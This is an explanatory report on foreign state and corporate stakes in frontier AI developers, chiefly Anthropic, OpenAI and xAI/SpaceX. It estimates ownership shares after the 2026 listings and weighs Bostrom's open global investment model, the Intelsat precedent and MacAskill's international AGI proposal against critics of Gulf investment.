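# Foreign sovereign and corporate ownership stakes in frontier AI developers

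## Foreign shareholders in frontier AI companies and why their stakes might matter

Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, are American but have many foreign shareholders. (xAI merged into SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, in February 2026.) Government investment funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore own shares in one or more of the three, as do a Saudi state-backed AI company, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank and several Asian chipmakers.

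If one country's companies come to earn most of the profits of advanced AI, other countries could, on paper, secure part of those profits by owning shares. A fund that owns 1 percent of Anthropic has a right to 1 percent of whatever Anthropic pays its shareholders, whether the fund is based in San Francisco or Singapore. It is less clear whether that right would survive once the profits became very large, and whether it brings anything besides money.

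Supporters of wide foreign ownership argue that it spreads the gains and gives the United States a reason to show restraint towards the countries that hold the shares. Critics worry that it gives other governments influence over a technology with military uses. A third view is that foreign stakes will last only as long as the home state, the country whose law governs the company, finds them useful. These arguments depend partly on the size of the stakes, and most published stakes are small.

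### What a share gives its owner, and what can go wrong

A share normally carries an economic claim, which is a right to part of the company's profits and value, and a voting right, which is a say in electing directors and in other company matters. If a company has 100 shares and pays out $50 million, the owner of one share receives $500,000 and has one of the 100 votes. Companies can also issue shares that separate these rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N stock, which goes mainly to business partners and has the same economic claim as ordinary shares but almost no votes.

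A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns. GIC, for example, manages Singapore's foreign reserves and invests them in shares, bonds and property in more than 40 countries. These funds get so much attention in a debate about countries because their gains go to the state. When GIC makes money on Anthropic, the gain goes into Singapore's national reserves rather than to a private investor.

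AI rents are the profits from advanced AI beyond what is needed to attract the capital and labour that produce it. Suppose a developer sells $100 billion of services a year. It spends $60 billion on chips, electricity and staff, and its investors would have accepted a return of $10 billion. The remaining $30 billion is rent. Investors can earn an ordinary return anywhere, so the argument about sharing AI's gains is mostly about this extra amount.

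Dilution is the fall in a shareholder's percentage when a company issues new shares to others. For example, someone with 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10 percent, but only 8 percent after the company sells 25 new shares to other people. Amazon could dilute Anthropic's other shareholders because it still holds loan notes that it can convert into Anthropic stock. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), converting them all would raise Amazon's stake from 14.7 to 23.8 percent. This would add about 12 new shares for every 100 existing ones, reducing a fund's 1 percent stake in Anthropic to about 0.9 percent.

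Expropriation is a more direct measure, in which a state takes private property, with or without payment. If a foreign fund owned $30 billion of shares in an AI developer, and the developer's home state took them and paid the fund $5 billion, that would be expropriation with partial payment. Nationalization is the expropriation of a whole company or industry.

The possibility of expropriation creates a commitment problem, in which a promise is not believed because whoever made it could later gain by breaking it. For example, a government that wants foreign money to pay for data centres might promise never to seize the investors' shares. Once the data centres are built, the government has what it needed and would profit from seizing the shares. Investors can foresee this, so they may stay away or insist on a low price.

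One remedy from bargaining theory is a hostage, something valuable that one side places within the other's reach to make its own promise believable. Medieval rulers, for example, sent their sons to live at a rival's court. Similarly, a Gulf government might promise the United States not to pass American chips on to China while its fund owns $25 billion of shares in American companies. The US government could freeze those shares if the Gulf government broke its promise, which gives it some reason to believe the promise. This is less comfortable for the Gulf government, because its shares only work as a hostage if the United States can take them.

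### Who owns what

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, has the widest spread of holdings, with stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched MGX in 2024, and its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) traces the idea for the fund to 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, and puts its target at more than $100 billion in assets.

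Anthropic had earlier turned down Gulf money, but in September 2025 it named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion funding round at a $183 billion valuation, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported. QIA invested again in the May 2026 round, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*, and has also backed xAI.

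Saudi investors have stakes in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Semafor lists Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, among xAI's investors. Humain invested $3 billion shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX. Kingdom Holding, Prince Alwaleed bin Talal's investment company, kept its Twitter shares when Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and they became xAI shares when he merged the two companies in 2025.

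Singapore has two state investors in Anthropic, GIC and Temasek. GIC appears to be the larger. It put more than $4.5 billion into three rounds and holds about 1 percent after the company's November listing, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. When Anthropic (2026) announced its $65 billion round in May, it named GIC as a co-leader and Temasek as a significant investor.

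The same announcement included several strategic partners, meaning shareholders that also do business with the company. The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK hynix invested as suppliers. NTTVC, a venture firm backed by the Japanese telephone group NTT, was among the financial investors. SK Telecom, a South Korean mobile operator, had invested $100 million in 2023. TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of most of the world's advanced chips, bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 through its subsidiary TSMC Partners.

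SoftBank has spent $64.6 billion on roughly 13 percent of OpenAI, according to Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* No other foreign holder of a frontier developer is known to own close to that percentage. SoftBank is a private-sector company with its own shareholders, so calling the stake "Japan's" is imprecise.

The table lists these holdings alongside the largest American ones. "Undisclosed" means that the cited announcements and press reports named the investor but gave no percentage.

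| Holder | Based in | Company | What is known of the investment | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | Anthropic | Bought in February, May and November 2026, and held shares before that | Undisclosed |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | OpenAI | Co-led the $122 billion round | Undisclosed |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | xAI/SpaceX | Joined xAI's $20 billion round | Undisclosed |
| QIA | Qatar | Anthropic | Rounds of September 2025 and May 2026 | Undisclosed |
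| QIA | Qatar | xAI/SpaceX | Invested in xAI | Undisclosed |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | xAI/SpaceX | $3 billion in xAI | Undisclosed |
| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic | Over $4.5 billion in three rounds | About 1% |
| Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic | Round of May 2026 | Undisclosed |
| SoftBank | Japan | OpenAI | $64.6 billion | About 13% |
| NTTVC | Japan | Anthropic | Round of May 2026 | Undisclosed |
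| Samsung, SK hynix | South Korea | Anthropic | Round of May 2026 | Undisclosed |
| TSMC Partners | Taiwan | Anthropic | Private sale of November 2026 | Under 0.2% (calculated below) |
| *Amazon* | *United States* | *Anthropic* | *Earlier investments and loan notes* | *14.6%* |
| *Google* | *United States* | *Anthropic* | *Loan notes and $10 billion in November 2026* | *13.4%* |
| *Seven co-founders* | *United States* | *Anthropic* | *Founders' shares* | *About 9% (calculated below)* |
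| *Microsoft* | *United States* | *OpenAI* | *Investments since 2019* | *About 27% in October 2025* |
| *OpenAI Foundation* | *United States* | *OpenAI* | *Nonprofit parent* | *About 26% in October 2025* |

The figures for Amazon and Google come from Zinner (2026), *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article that draws on the company's final prospectus. The founders' figure is calculated from their pledge to give away 80 percent of their equity. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values the pledged shares at $112 billion at the offer price, so the founders' whole stake would be worth $140 billion, a little over 9 percent of a $1.5 trillion company. The OpenAI percentages for Microsoft and the Foundation date from the company's reorganisation, and later share issues have lowered both.

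GIC's 1 percent stake is large for a purely financial investor, though tiny next to Amazon's. Hedgeweek's *Coatue poised for multibillion-dollar gain from $10.5bn Anthropic stake* describes the American fund Coatue's early investment, which comes to about 0.7 percent.

### The share sales of 2026

Until June 2026 all three developers were privately held, and outsiders learned what a stake was worth only when a developer negotiated a new funding round. SpaceX changed that for xAI when it raised $75 billion in a public offering that month, and Anthropic followed with a larger offering in November. Foreign shareholders now include ordinary households that buy shares through online brokerages. *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors* (Lim, 2026) reports that, according to online brokerages in Singapore, Anthropic was the most-traded stock on its first day, ahead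 of SpaceX's debut.

Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed (The Business Times, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*, 2026). The $1.5 trillion valuation is "fully diluted", meaning that it counts employee stock options and similar rights as if they were already shares, and it implies a total of roughly 18 billion shares. After the bankers used their option to buy extra stock, the public sale came to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of Class N stock at the same price in a private sale, bringing the total raised to $119.5 billion.

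TSMC Partners was the only foreign buyer among the seven, and its purchase was small. Technopolis News reports that Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each. Zinner puts AMD's purchase at $2.5 billion and Broadcom's at about $1 billion. That leaves about $2.5 billion of the $26 billion for Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners together, so TSMC Partners cannot have bought much more than 0.17 percent of the company.

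The stock closed its first day, November 19, at $97.17. Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that a spokesperson told Bloomberg News MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic at that price. The gain is unrealised because MGX has not sold, and the shares fell to $88.91 the next day.

The gain also gives a rough idea of how much MGX owns. At $97.17 the whole company was worth about $1.76 trillion, fully diluted. The stake must be worth more than the gain on it, so the floor is $20 billion out of $1.76 trillion, or 1.1 percent. Beyond that, everything depends on what MGX paid:

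- In February 2026 MGX co-led a round at a valuation of $380 billion. After allowing for shares issued since, the price then was about a quarter of the November 19 close. Three quarters of the value of shares bought in that round would be gain, so a $20 billion gain would mean a stake of about $27 billion, or 1.5 percent.
- In May it joined the round at $965 billion, when the price was about six tenths of the November close. If MGX had bought everything in May, the same gain would require a stake of nearly $50 billion, or 2.8 percent.

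MGX bought shares in both rounds and already held some before February, so a stake of about 1.5 to 2 percent seems most likely. It also bought more in the offering, and those shares add to its stake but add little to its gain.

GIC's position is easier to value. Its stake of about 1 percent in Anthropic, for which it paid about $4.5 billion, was worth $15 billion at the offer price. The fund intends to remain a shareholder, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). A private buyer, the Dubai property developer Hussain Sajwani, has a much larger percentage gain. He paid $50 million in 2024 for Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX and now values them at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*.

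OpenAI has no public share price, so SoftBank's reported gain depends on its own valuation of its stake. At the end of September, SoftBank had invested $54.6 billion and valued the holding at $99.6 billion, a paper gain of about $45 billion. It then invested a final $10 billion. Adding that at cost gives about $110 billion for 13 percent, which implies a value for OpenAI of around $840 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* gives OpenAI's latest private valuation target as $1.25 trillion, reduced from an earlier target. SoftBank has also borrowed $10 billion under a loan linked to its OpenAI shares. Singh explains that the shares are not formally pledged, but a large fall in their value can force SoftBank to put up more cash or repay.

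These gains are good evidence that foreigners have shared in the rise of AI companies so far, but weaker evidence that they can keep doing so by buying shares now, because a share price already reflects the profits that buyers expect. GIC made its first purchase when Anthropic was valued at $183 billion. Investors who bought in the offering paid for a company worth eight times as much, and will earn more than an ordinary return only if AI turns out even more profitable than a $1.5 trillion valuation assumes. A late buyer gets something closer to insurance, a holding that pays well if AI profits are enormous, when the buyer's own economy may be struggling to compete. That insurance could still be worth having, though it costs much more than it did in 2025.

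### How much of each company is in foreign hands

No public source gives a total for any of the three companies. The table below gives a range for Anthropic, based partly on guesswork. The figures for GIC, MGX and TSMC come from the calculations above. The upper figures for QIA and Temasek assume that neither owns more than GIC, which seems fair because CNA calls GIC one of the largest investors. The private investors include Sajwani, with a little under 0.2 percent, and the Scottish fund manager Baillie Gifford, which invested $1.5 billion over three rounds and probably owns about 0.3 percent. The last line assumes that foreigners bought between 10 and 40 percent of the shares in the public offering, and those shares represent about 6.2 percent of the company.

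| Foreign holders of Anthropic | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| GIC | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| MGX | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| QIA and Temasek together | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Samsung, SK hynix, NTTVC and TSMC Partners | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Baillie Gifford, Sajwani, SK Telecom and other private investors | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Foreign buyers in the public offering | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| **Total** | **3.7%** | **11.2%** |

Foreigners directly own between 4 and 11 percent of Anthropic, worth about $55 billion to $170 billion at the offer price. State funds account for 2.5 to 5.8 percentage points of that.

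The lower half of the range is more plausible, because the funding rounds were too small for foreign investors to have bought much more. The $13 billion raised in September 2025 bought 7.1 percent of the company at the time, the $30 billion raised in February 2026 bought 7.9 percent, and the $50 billion of the May round that did not come from the big cloud companies bought 5.2 percent. After dilution, these stakes add up to about 17 percent of Anthropic today. To reach the high estimate, foreign investors would have to have supplied nearly half of that money, but American funds led the May round and make up most of its listed investors.

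OpenAI has the largest foreign share, and most of it belongs to SoftBank. MGX has invested in OpenAI at least six times, since Varghese counts its part in the $122 billion round as a fifth follow-on investment. If MGX owns 0.5 to 3 percent of OpenAI, its stake is worth at most $25 billion, about the same as its Anthropic stake. The figure for all other foreign investors, another 0.5 to 3 percent, is a guess. With SoftBank's 13 percent, the total is 14 to 19 percent.

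The estimate for SpaceX is even less certain. The merger terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the combined company. Humain's $3 billion investment, equal to 1.2 percent of xAI at the merger price, became about 0.24 percent of SpaceX. If foreigners owned 10 to 25 percent of xAI, they now own 2 to 5 percent of the combined company. If they also owned 2 to 6 percent of SpaceX before the merger, that adds 1.6 to 4.8 points. The $75 billion offering was less than 6 percent of the company at any valuation above the merger's $1.25 trillion, and foreign buyers of it might add 0.3 to 2.4 points. The total is 4 to 12 percent. Much of SpaceX's value comes from rockets and satellites, so this stake is worth less as a claim on AI profits than the same percentage of Anthropic.

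Better filings would narrow these ranges only a little. US rules require a listed company to name holders of more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares, and a stake the size of GIC's is well below that. Large investment managers must list their US-traded shares every quarter, and the first such lists to include Anthropic are due in February 2027. These lists identify the manager but often not the investors whose money it manages. Brokers hold most listed shares in their own names on behalf of customers. Some investors in American venture funds are foreign governments, but the funds rarely publish who their investors are. OpenAI is a private company and does not have to publish a list of shareholders.

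A holder's nationality can also overstate or understate foreign ownership. MGX closed its first fund with $49 billion in commitments, and Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reported that Abu Dhabi had turned to outside investors for the first time. Those investors own part of whatever the fund holds, and some of them may well be American. Amazon and Google count as American holders of Anthropic, but they have shareholders all over the world. If foreigners own a fifth of the two companies, they have an indirect claim on another 5.6 percent of Anthropic, which may be as much as all the foreign funds, chipmakers and private investors own directly.

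## The case that wide foreign ownership would share the gains and restrain the leading state

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the fullest case for foreign shareholding in AI companies. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, while selling shares to investors worldwide. Governments would regulate these companies but not own or run them.

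Bostrom describes the model as close to current practice. He proposes it tentatively, mainly so that people can compare it with plans for a government project or a new international body. Since the paper appeared in July 2025, the listings of SpaceX and Anthropic have brought practice closer to the model by letting ordinary investors abroad buy shares.

### The five elements

Wide international shareholding is the core of the model. Bostrom would welcome foreign governments as buyers, including rivals of the United States, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. No country is near that limit at Anthropic, where a 20 percent stake would have cost $300 billion at the offer price.

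Profits and votes can be separated, so a large foreign stake might bring little say. In the paper's illustration, Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A, but only citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI could buy Class B or C, and founders might receive Class C. If Class C made up 1 percent of the shares and Class A the rest, the Class C holders would have 91 percent of the votes.

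The proposal would also reduce the risk of expropriation. The US government would promise not to nationalize the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. The company would organize itself to make a seizure legally difficult and less valuable to the government.

Stronger corporate governance means a board that meets more often than usual and has its own resources for checking on the company. The company could also be a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public mission against profit. Bostrom hopes charities with a duty to all of humanity would own a good part of the shares.

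Under the government framework for responsible development, the home state sets safety standards, vets staff to prevent espionage, and can block a product or halt research. Bostrom expects AI to advance faster than officials can write rules, so the framework may need regular meetings between ministers and the company, officials working inside it, or a formal partnership. A dangerous project would then need approval from both the company and the government, whereas a state-run project needs only the government's.

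International agreements are the last element, and the model works without them. States could begin with informal pledges and later add treaties on AI safety, arms control or non-aggression.

Bostrom distinguishes versions by where the companies are based and whether there are several competing developers ("OGI-N") or a single leader ("OGI-1"). A US-based single leader might receive subsidies and an exemption from antitrust law, while the government kept advanced chips from its competitors. With no rival close behind, it could pause and test a dangerous system. Under competition, a company that pauses risks falling behind, but competition also lowers prices and stops one company from collecting all the profit. Bostrom does not choose between the two. The present arrangement is closest to a US version with several companies, which lets foreign holders buy shares in all the contenders instead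 of guessing the winner.

The model could in principle work in any country. A reader on the discussion site LessWrong objected that China offers foreign investors little legal protection. Bostrom replied that a Chinese version would by definition include reliable protection, so the objection makes that version less likely but no less desirable. His answer is fair, but the same limit applies to the United States, because the model is available only where investors believe the home state's promises.

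### Why shares and not a treaty

Bostrom's argument begins with the Fifth Amendment, which requires the US government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. Foreign shareholders can sue for that compensation in American courts. A treaty is easier to undo, because Congress can override it by passing a later statute, and the other country then has no remedy in those courts.

The paper's most telling example is the atomic bomb. Britain and Canada worked on the bomb with the United States during the Second World War, and in 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to keep cooperating after the war. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut the allies off from technology they had helped to develop. Britain then spent heavily to recreate it alone.

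Another of Bostrom's examples supports the argument less well. In 1868 the United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux by treaty, but it seized them in 1876–77 after prospectors found gold. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million in 1980. They have refused the money, which has grown to around $2 billion, because they want the land. Because the Court treated the seizure as a taking of property under the Fifth Amendment, the case also shows how slowly property rights can work. The Sioux kept a right to compensation, but they waited a century for a ruling and did not get the land back.

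Bostrom also argues that shares give influential people a reason to defend the arrangement. Politicians, pension funds and wealthy families who own part of an AI company would lose money if the government seized it. Multinationals that build in countries with weak courts take on prominent local families as partners for the same reason. Current AI executives and investors would resist this model less than nationalization, which makes it easier to adopt.

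A similar incentive should work on rival states. A government that owns part of the leading American developer gains when that developer succeeds, so it has less reason to race against or sabotage it. Bostrom expects only a modest effect and concedes that rivals will not give up their own AI projects for a few shares. The United States could still refuse to sell them its best systems, and dividends would not make up for military weakness. The argument also depends on whether owning shares changes how governments and elites behave, which is an empirical question.

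These incentives protect foreign shareholders less than they protect the company. American shareholders would fight a nationalization because they would lose their shares. But if the government cancelled only the foreign shares, and foreigners owned 10 percent, every other shareholder's claim on the profits would grow by a ninth. Some Americans would still object because they feared being next or scaring off foreign capital, but they would have much less at stake.

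The remaining arguments are that wide foreign ownership would be faster and cheaper to arrange than a new international body. The companies, courts and stock exchanges already exist, and Anthropic's November share sales alone raised $119.5 billion. A new body would need a treaty, a headquarters and a budget that many governments could not afford.

### What the paper concedes about expropriation

Bostrom acknowledges that American property rights can be broken. During the Great Depression, the government cancelled contract clauses that promised payment in gold, and the Supreme Court upheld this five to four. Japanese Americans lost homes and businesses when the government interned them during the Second World War, and Congress did not authorize payments of $20,000 to each survivor until 1988. Emergency laws have allowed presidents to freeze or seize foreign assets. With enough political support,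 Americans could amend the Constitution to permit a mass seizure.

AI companies may also be easier targets for seizure than similar arms manufacturers. Weapons makers protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in important political districts. An AI company might earn far more with far fewer employees, and voters might blame it for unemployment. To counter this, Bostrom proposes giving more people a stake in the company's success. But the temptation to seize the company grows with its profits, and this is the basis of the argument that a rising leader will break its word.

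The paper suggests that, as safeguards, government leaders could repeat their promises in public and write them into law, and the company could hold some of its intellectual property through overseas subsidiaries. The company could also place data centres in several countries, which could seize them if the United States broke the agreement.

The most unusual safeguard is a shared kill switch. For example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key and send regular signals to the company's American data centres, which would run only while they received at least four valid signals. At least six governments would have to withhold their signals to shut the data centres down, and they could do so until the United States honoured foreign shareholders' rights.

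The United States would be unlikely to accept this because it would give foreign holders real power. Data centres abroad raise a milder version of the same problem because they are harder to protect from spies, and Bostrom recommends them only as far as security allows. Public promises are the safeguard Washington would accept most readily, but they are also the easiest to break.

### The Manhattan Project and CERN

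Bostrom compares the model with three historical ones. People who want the US government to develop AGI itself look to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The state would pay for everything and control the result. Bostrom objects that this excludes the 95.8 percent of humanity who are not American, and might exclude most Americans too. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died.

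CERN, the European physics laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, is the model for a joint project of many governments. Such a project would be fairer to other countries than a purely American one, but Bostrom expects it to be slow and expensive, and doubts that it could keep secrets with staff from all over the world. Particle physicists can work without secrecy, but AI developers may need to stop thieves from copying a system before it is safe to release. A joint laboratory would also not prevent competing projects unless governments agreed to ban them.

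### Intelsat, where states were the shareholders

Intelsat, an international organisation that owned the satellites carrying telephone calls and television between continents, is a closer precedent. Its member states held investment shares and expected a return on them. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, the United States could have built the system alone in the early 1960s. It chose partners to win over developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private network that served only rich countries.

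Governments signed the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) in August 1964, and Britain published it two years later. Each member, either a government or a telecommunications body that it chose, had a quota. The quota fixed its share of the costs, its share of ownership and its votes. The negotiators based quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic, which favoured the United States:

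| Member | Quota and votes | Share of the $200 million estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | $122 million |
| United Kingdom | 8.4% | $16.8 million |
| France | 6.1% | $12.2 million |
| West Germany | 6.1% | $12.2 million |
| Canada | 3.75% | $7.5 million |
| Australia | 2.75% | $5.5 million |
| Japan | 2.0% | $4 million |
| Twelve others | 9.9% | $19.8 million |

Users of the satellites paid charges, and the part that covered the return on capital went to members in proportion to their quotas. New members could take up to 17 percent in total, which would reduce existing members' quotas proportionally. The US quota could therefore fall from 61 percent to no lower than 50.6 percent.

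On most questions the United States could outvote everyone else. But fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite, needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 points from others. Britain and France together could supply these, but Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so a united Europe could block a decision. For the most urgent matters, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days, so the United States could then proceed over European objections if all three non-European allies agreed.

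The permanent rules gave the allies more influence. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), which took effect in 1973, tied each member's investment share to its actual use of the satellites. Votes on the board followed these shares, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the total, and any excess was divided equally among the others. Important decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, with at least four governors in favour, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40 percent, the United States could block the first route but could not block the second on its own. Five or more small members from the same region could form a group and have a seat on the board, however little they had invested. In the Assembly of Parties, which considered general policy and amendments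 to the treaty, every state had one vote.

Intelsat is good evidence that a leading state will sometimes share ownership and accept a smaller vote over time. It also weakens Bostrom's claim that treaty bodies are slow. The first agreement came two years after the American law that authorised it, and the satellites covered every continent by 1969. The permanent agreement took about four years to negotiate and ratify, but the system kept running under the interim rules during that time.

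The parallel with AI is weaker because less was at stake in Intelsat. Forethought's history puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion today, less than a fifth of what Anthropic raised in a month. Armed forces built their own classified satellites, so sharing the commercial system gave away little military power. Military and commercial uses are harder to separate in a general-purpose AI model. American interest in Intelsat also faded after the Cold War, when Intelsat had rivals and the United States and the Soviet Union were no longer competing for the loyalty of developing countries. Its members privatised it in 2001.

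### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill based a concrete plan on this history in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Nine founding countries would own most of an international project, which would hire companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI to build AGI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The last four are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Members would agree not to train the most powerful models outside the project.

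The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 23 percent would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. The last 10 percent would go to all countries that followed the rules, with half split equally and half divided by population. If 190 countries qualified, a country of 55 million people would receive about 0.06 percent of the total equity for free.

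Only countries could vote, and their votes would be weighted by equity. The United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The requirement for founders' agreement matters because without it the United States could take even major decisions alone. If companies bought all of the 23 percent for sale, those shares would carry no votes, and the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, just over two-thirds. The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out this requirement, so it could allow that outcome. The 1964 rules avoided the problem by requiring a fixed number of allied votes on top of the largest member's, however many it had.

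MacAskill adds physical safeguards like Bostrom's. Half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States, every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of an encrypted copy of the model. He only tentatively favours the whole idea, and worries that it would be more bureaucratic than well-regulated private companies and would concentrate power more.

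| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | MacAskill's proposal | Bostrom's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How a country gets its share** | Forecast telephone traffic | Actual use | Treaty allocation, with some for sale | Buying shares |
| **US votes** | 61%, and never below 50.6% | At most 40% on the board | At least 52% | No set figure |
| **Private owners** | Only telecommunications bodies chosen by governments | Only telecommunications bodies chosen by governments | Yes, without votes | Yes, with votes |
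| **Free share for poor countries** | No | No | Yes | No |

The two AI proposals would treat today's foreign holders differently. Bostrom would leave their shares in place and strengthen them. Under MacAskill's plan, the project would own the models, so GIC's and MGX's stakes in Anthropic would become stakes in a contractor. Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are not among the project's founders and would have to buy into it separately.

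### Objections about fairness and shareholder rule

The most obvious objection is that shareholders vote according to their wealth, while citizens each have one vote. Bostrom answers that ownership would be even more unequal under an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. For an American state project it would be 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because everyone else would have none.

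This holds for shares in general, but probably not for the present owners of frontier developers. Suppose Americans own 90 percent of Anthropic, and the richest 1 percent of them own 54 percent of that, the same proportion as of American listed shares. If other Americans split the rest equally and 80 million foreigners split the remaining 10 percent, the Gini coefficient is about 0.97. Actual holdings are certainly less equal. Foreign ownership would have to spread much more widely before it shared the gains more equally than a state project that treated all Americans equally, although Bostrom is right that a state project might not treat them equally.

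Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised a different complaint about fairness on LessWrong. He had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he did not want to encourage another AI company. In his view, the model legitimises enormous gains for founders and early investors who made a catastrophe more likely. The founders' stake in Anthropic is worth around $140 billion. Bostrom replied that people had invested under the existing rules, and that society should be reluctant to confiscate their gains afterwards. Governments could still add higher tax brackets for the largest fortunes, as long as the rates stayed well below 100 percent. This would limit the windfall, but most of the revenue would go to the United States and do little for foreigners.

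Other readers doubted that shareholders would put safety before profit, citing tobacco and fossil fuels. Bostrom replies that the government can forbid harmful products, and that shareholders have more to lose from a badly run AI company than from an ordinary one because its products could harm them directly. Both points have some force, but the second check on a dangerous project is useful only if the company and the government want different things. If the company wants profits and the government wants tax revenue and a lead over China, both may approve the same risky system. Competition makes this worse, as Bostrom admits, because a company that holds back a product may lose the business to a competitor.

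A related criticism is that the people who run a company can benefit from it in ways that ordinary shareholders cannot. They might design a powerful AI to favour themselves over others, including the company's other owners. Bostrom answered that officials and charity executives also abuse their positions, and asked for a reason to think companies are worse. This is a reasonable defence of companies against governments, but it does little to address the risk to a minority shareholder abroad, who receives dividends but not the influence that comes from controlling the system.

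Poor countries have the weakest position, since they can afford few shares or none. Bostrom accepts that this is unfair but argues that they would get even less from an American state project. Governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for people who cannot, but this would be expensive, since 0.1 percent of Anthropic cost $1.5 billion at the offer price. Bostrom also suggests that AI might create so much wealth that a slightly generous owner could make everyone rich by giving away 0.1 percent of it, though he doubts that anyone should rely on this. MacAskill's reserved 10 percent is a better answer, because poor countries would receive it by right instead of depending on an owner's goodwill, but it needs the treaty that Bostrom's model is designed to avoid.

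## The case that foreign stakes give other governments too much influence

Critics of Gulf investment think a government that buys shares in an American AI company may care less about the company's success than about getting advanced chips, technical knowledge or goodwill in Washington. Bostrom, by contrast, expects owners to want the company to succeed, and would let even rival governments buy shares. A government does not need a large stake or many votes to pursue its other aims. A company that hopes for more money from a government's fund may do that government favours, and so may American officials who want the fund to invest. Because frontier models have military uses, those favours could harm the United States more than the investment helps it.

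Democrats in Congress have pressed this case hardest, including the most senior Democrats on the House intelligence, armed services and foreign affairs committees. Some Republicans agree with part of it. The Cipher Brief reported that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called for "verifiable guardrails" on an Emirati AI deal because China was seeking indirect access to American technology. The security researcher Adamson (2025), in *The UAE’s Trump-Era AI Strategy*, warned the Trump administration early on about the UAE's efforts to court it for chips.

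Most of these critics object mainly to chip exports and say little about share ownership, but Anthropic objected, at least at first, to the foreign investment itself.

### How Anthropic came to accept Gulf money

In 2024 the bankrupt exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, then worth more than $1 billion. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, and its founders had the right to reject other buyers. But Kurko (2025) reports in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* that an investment firm from the United Arab Emirates, another Gulf state, bought part of the FTX stake.

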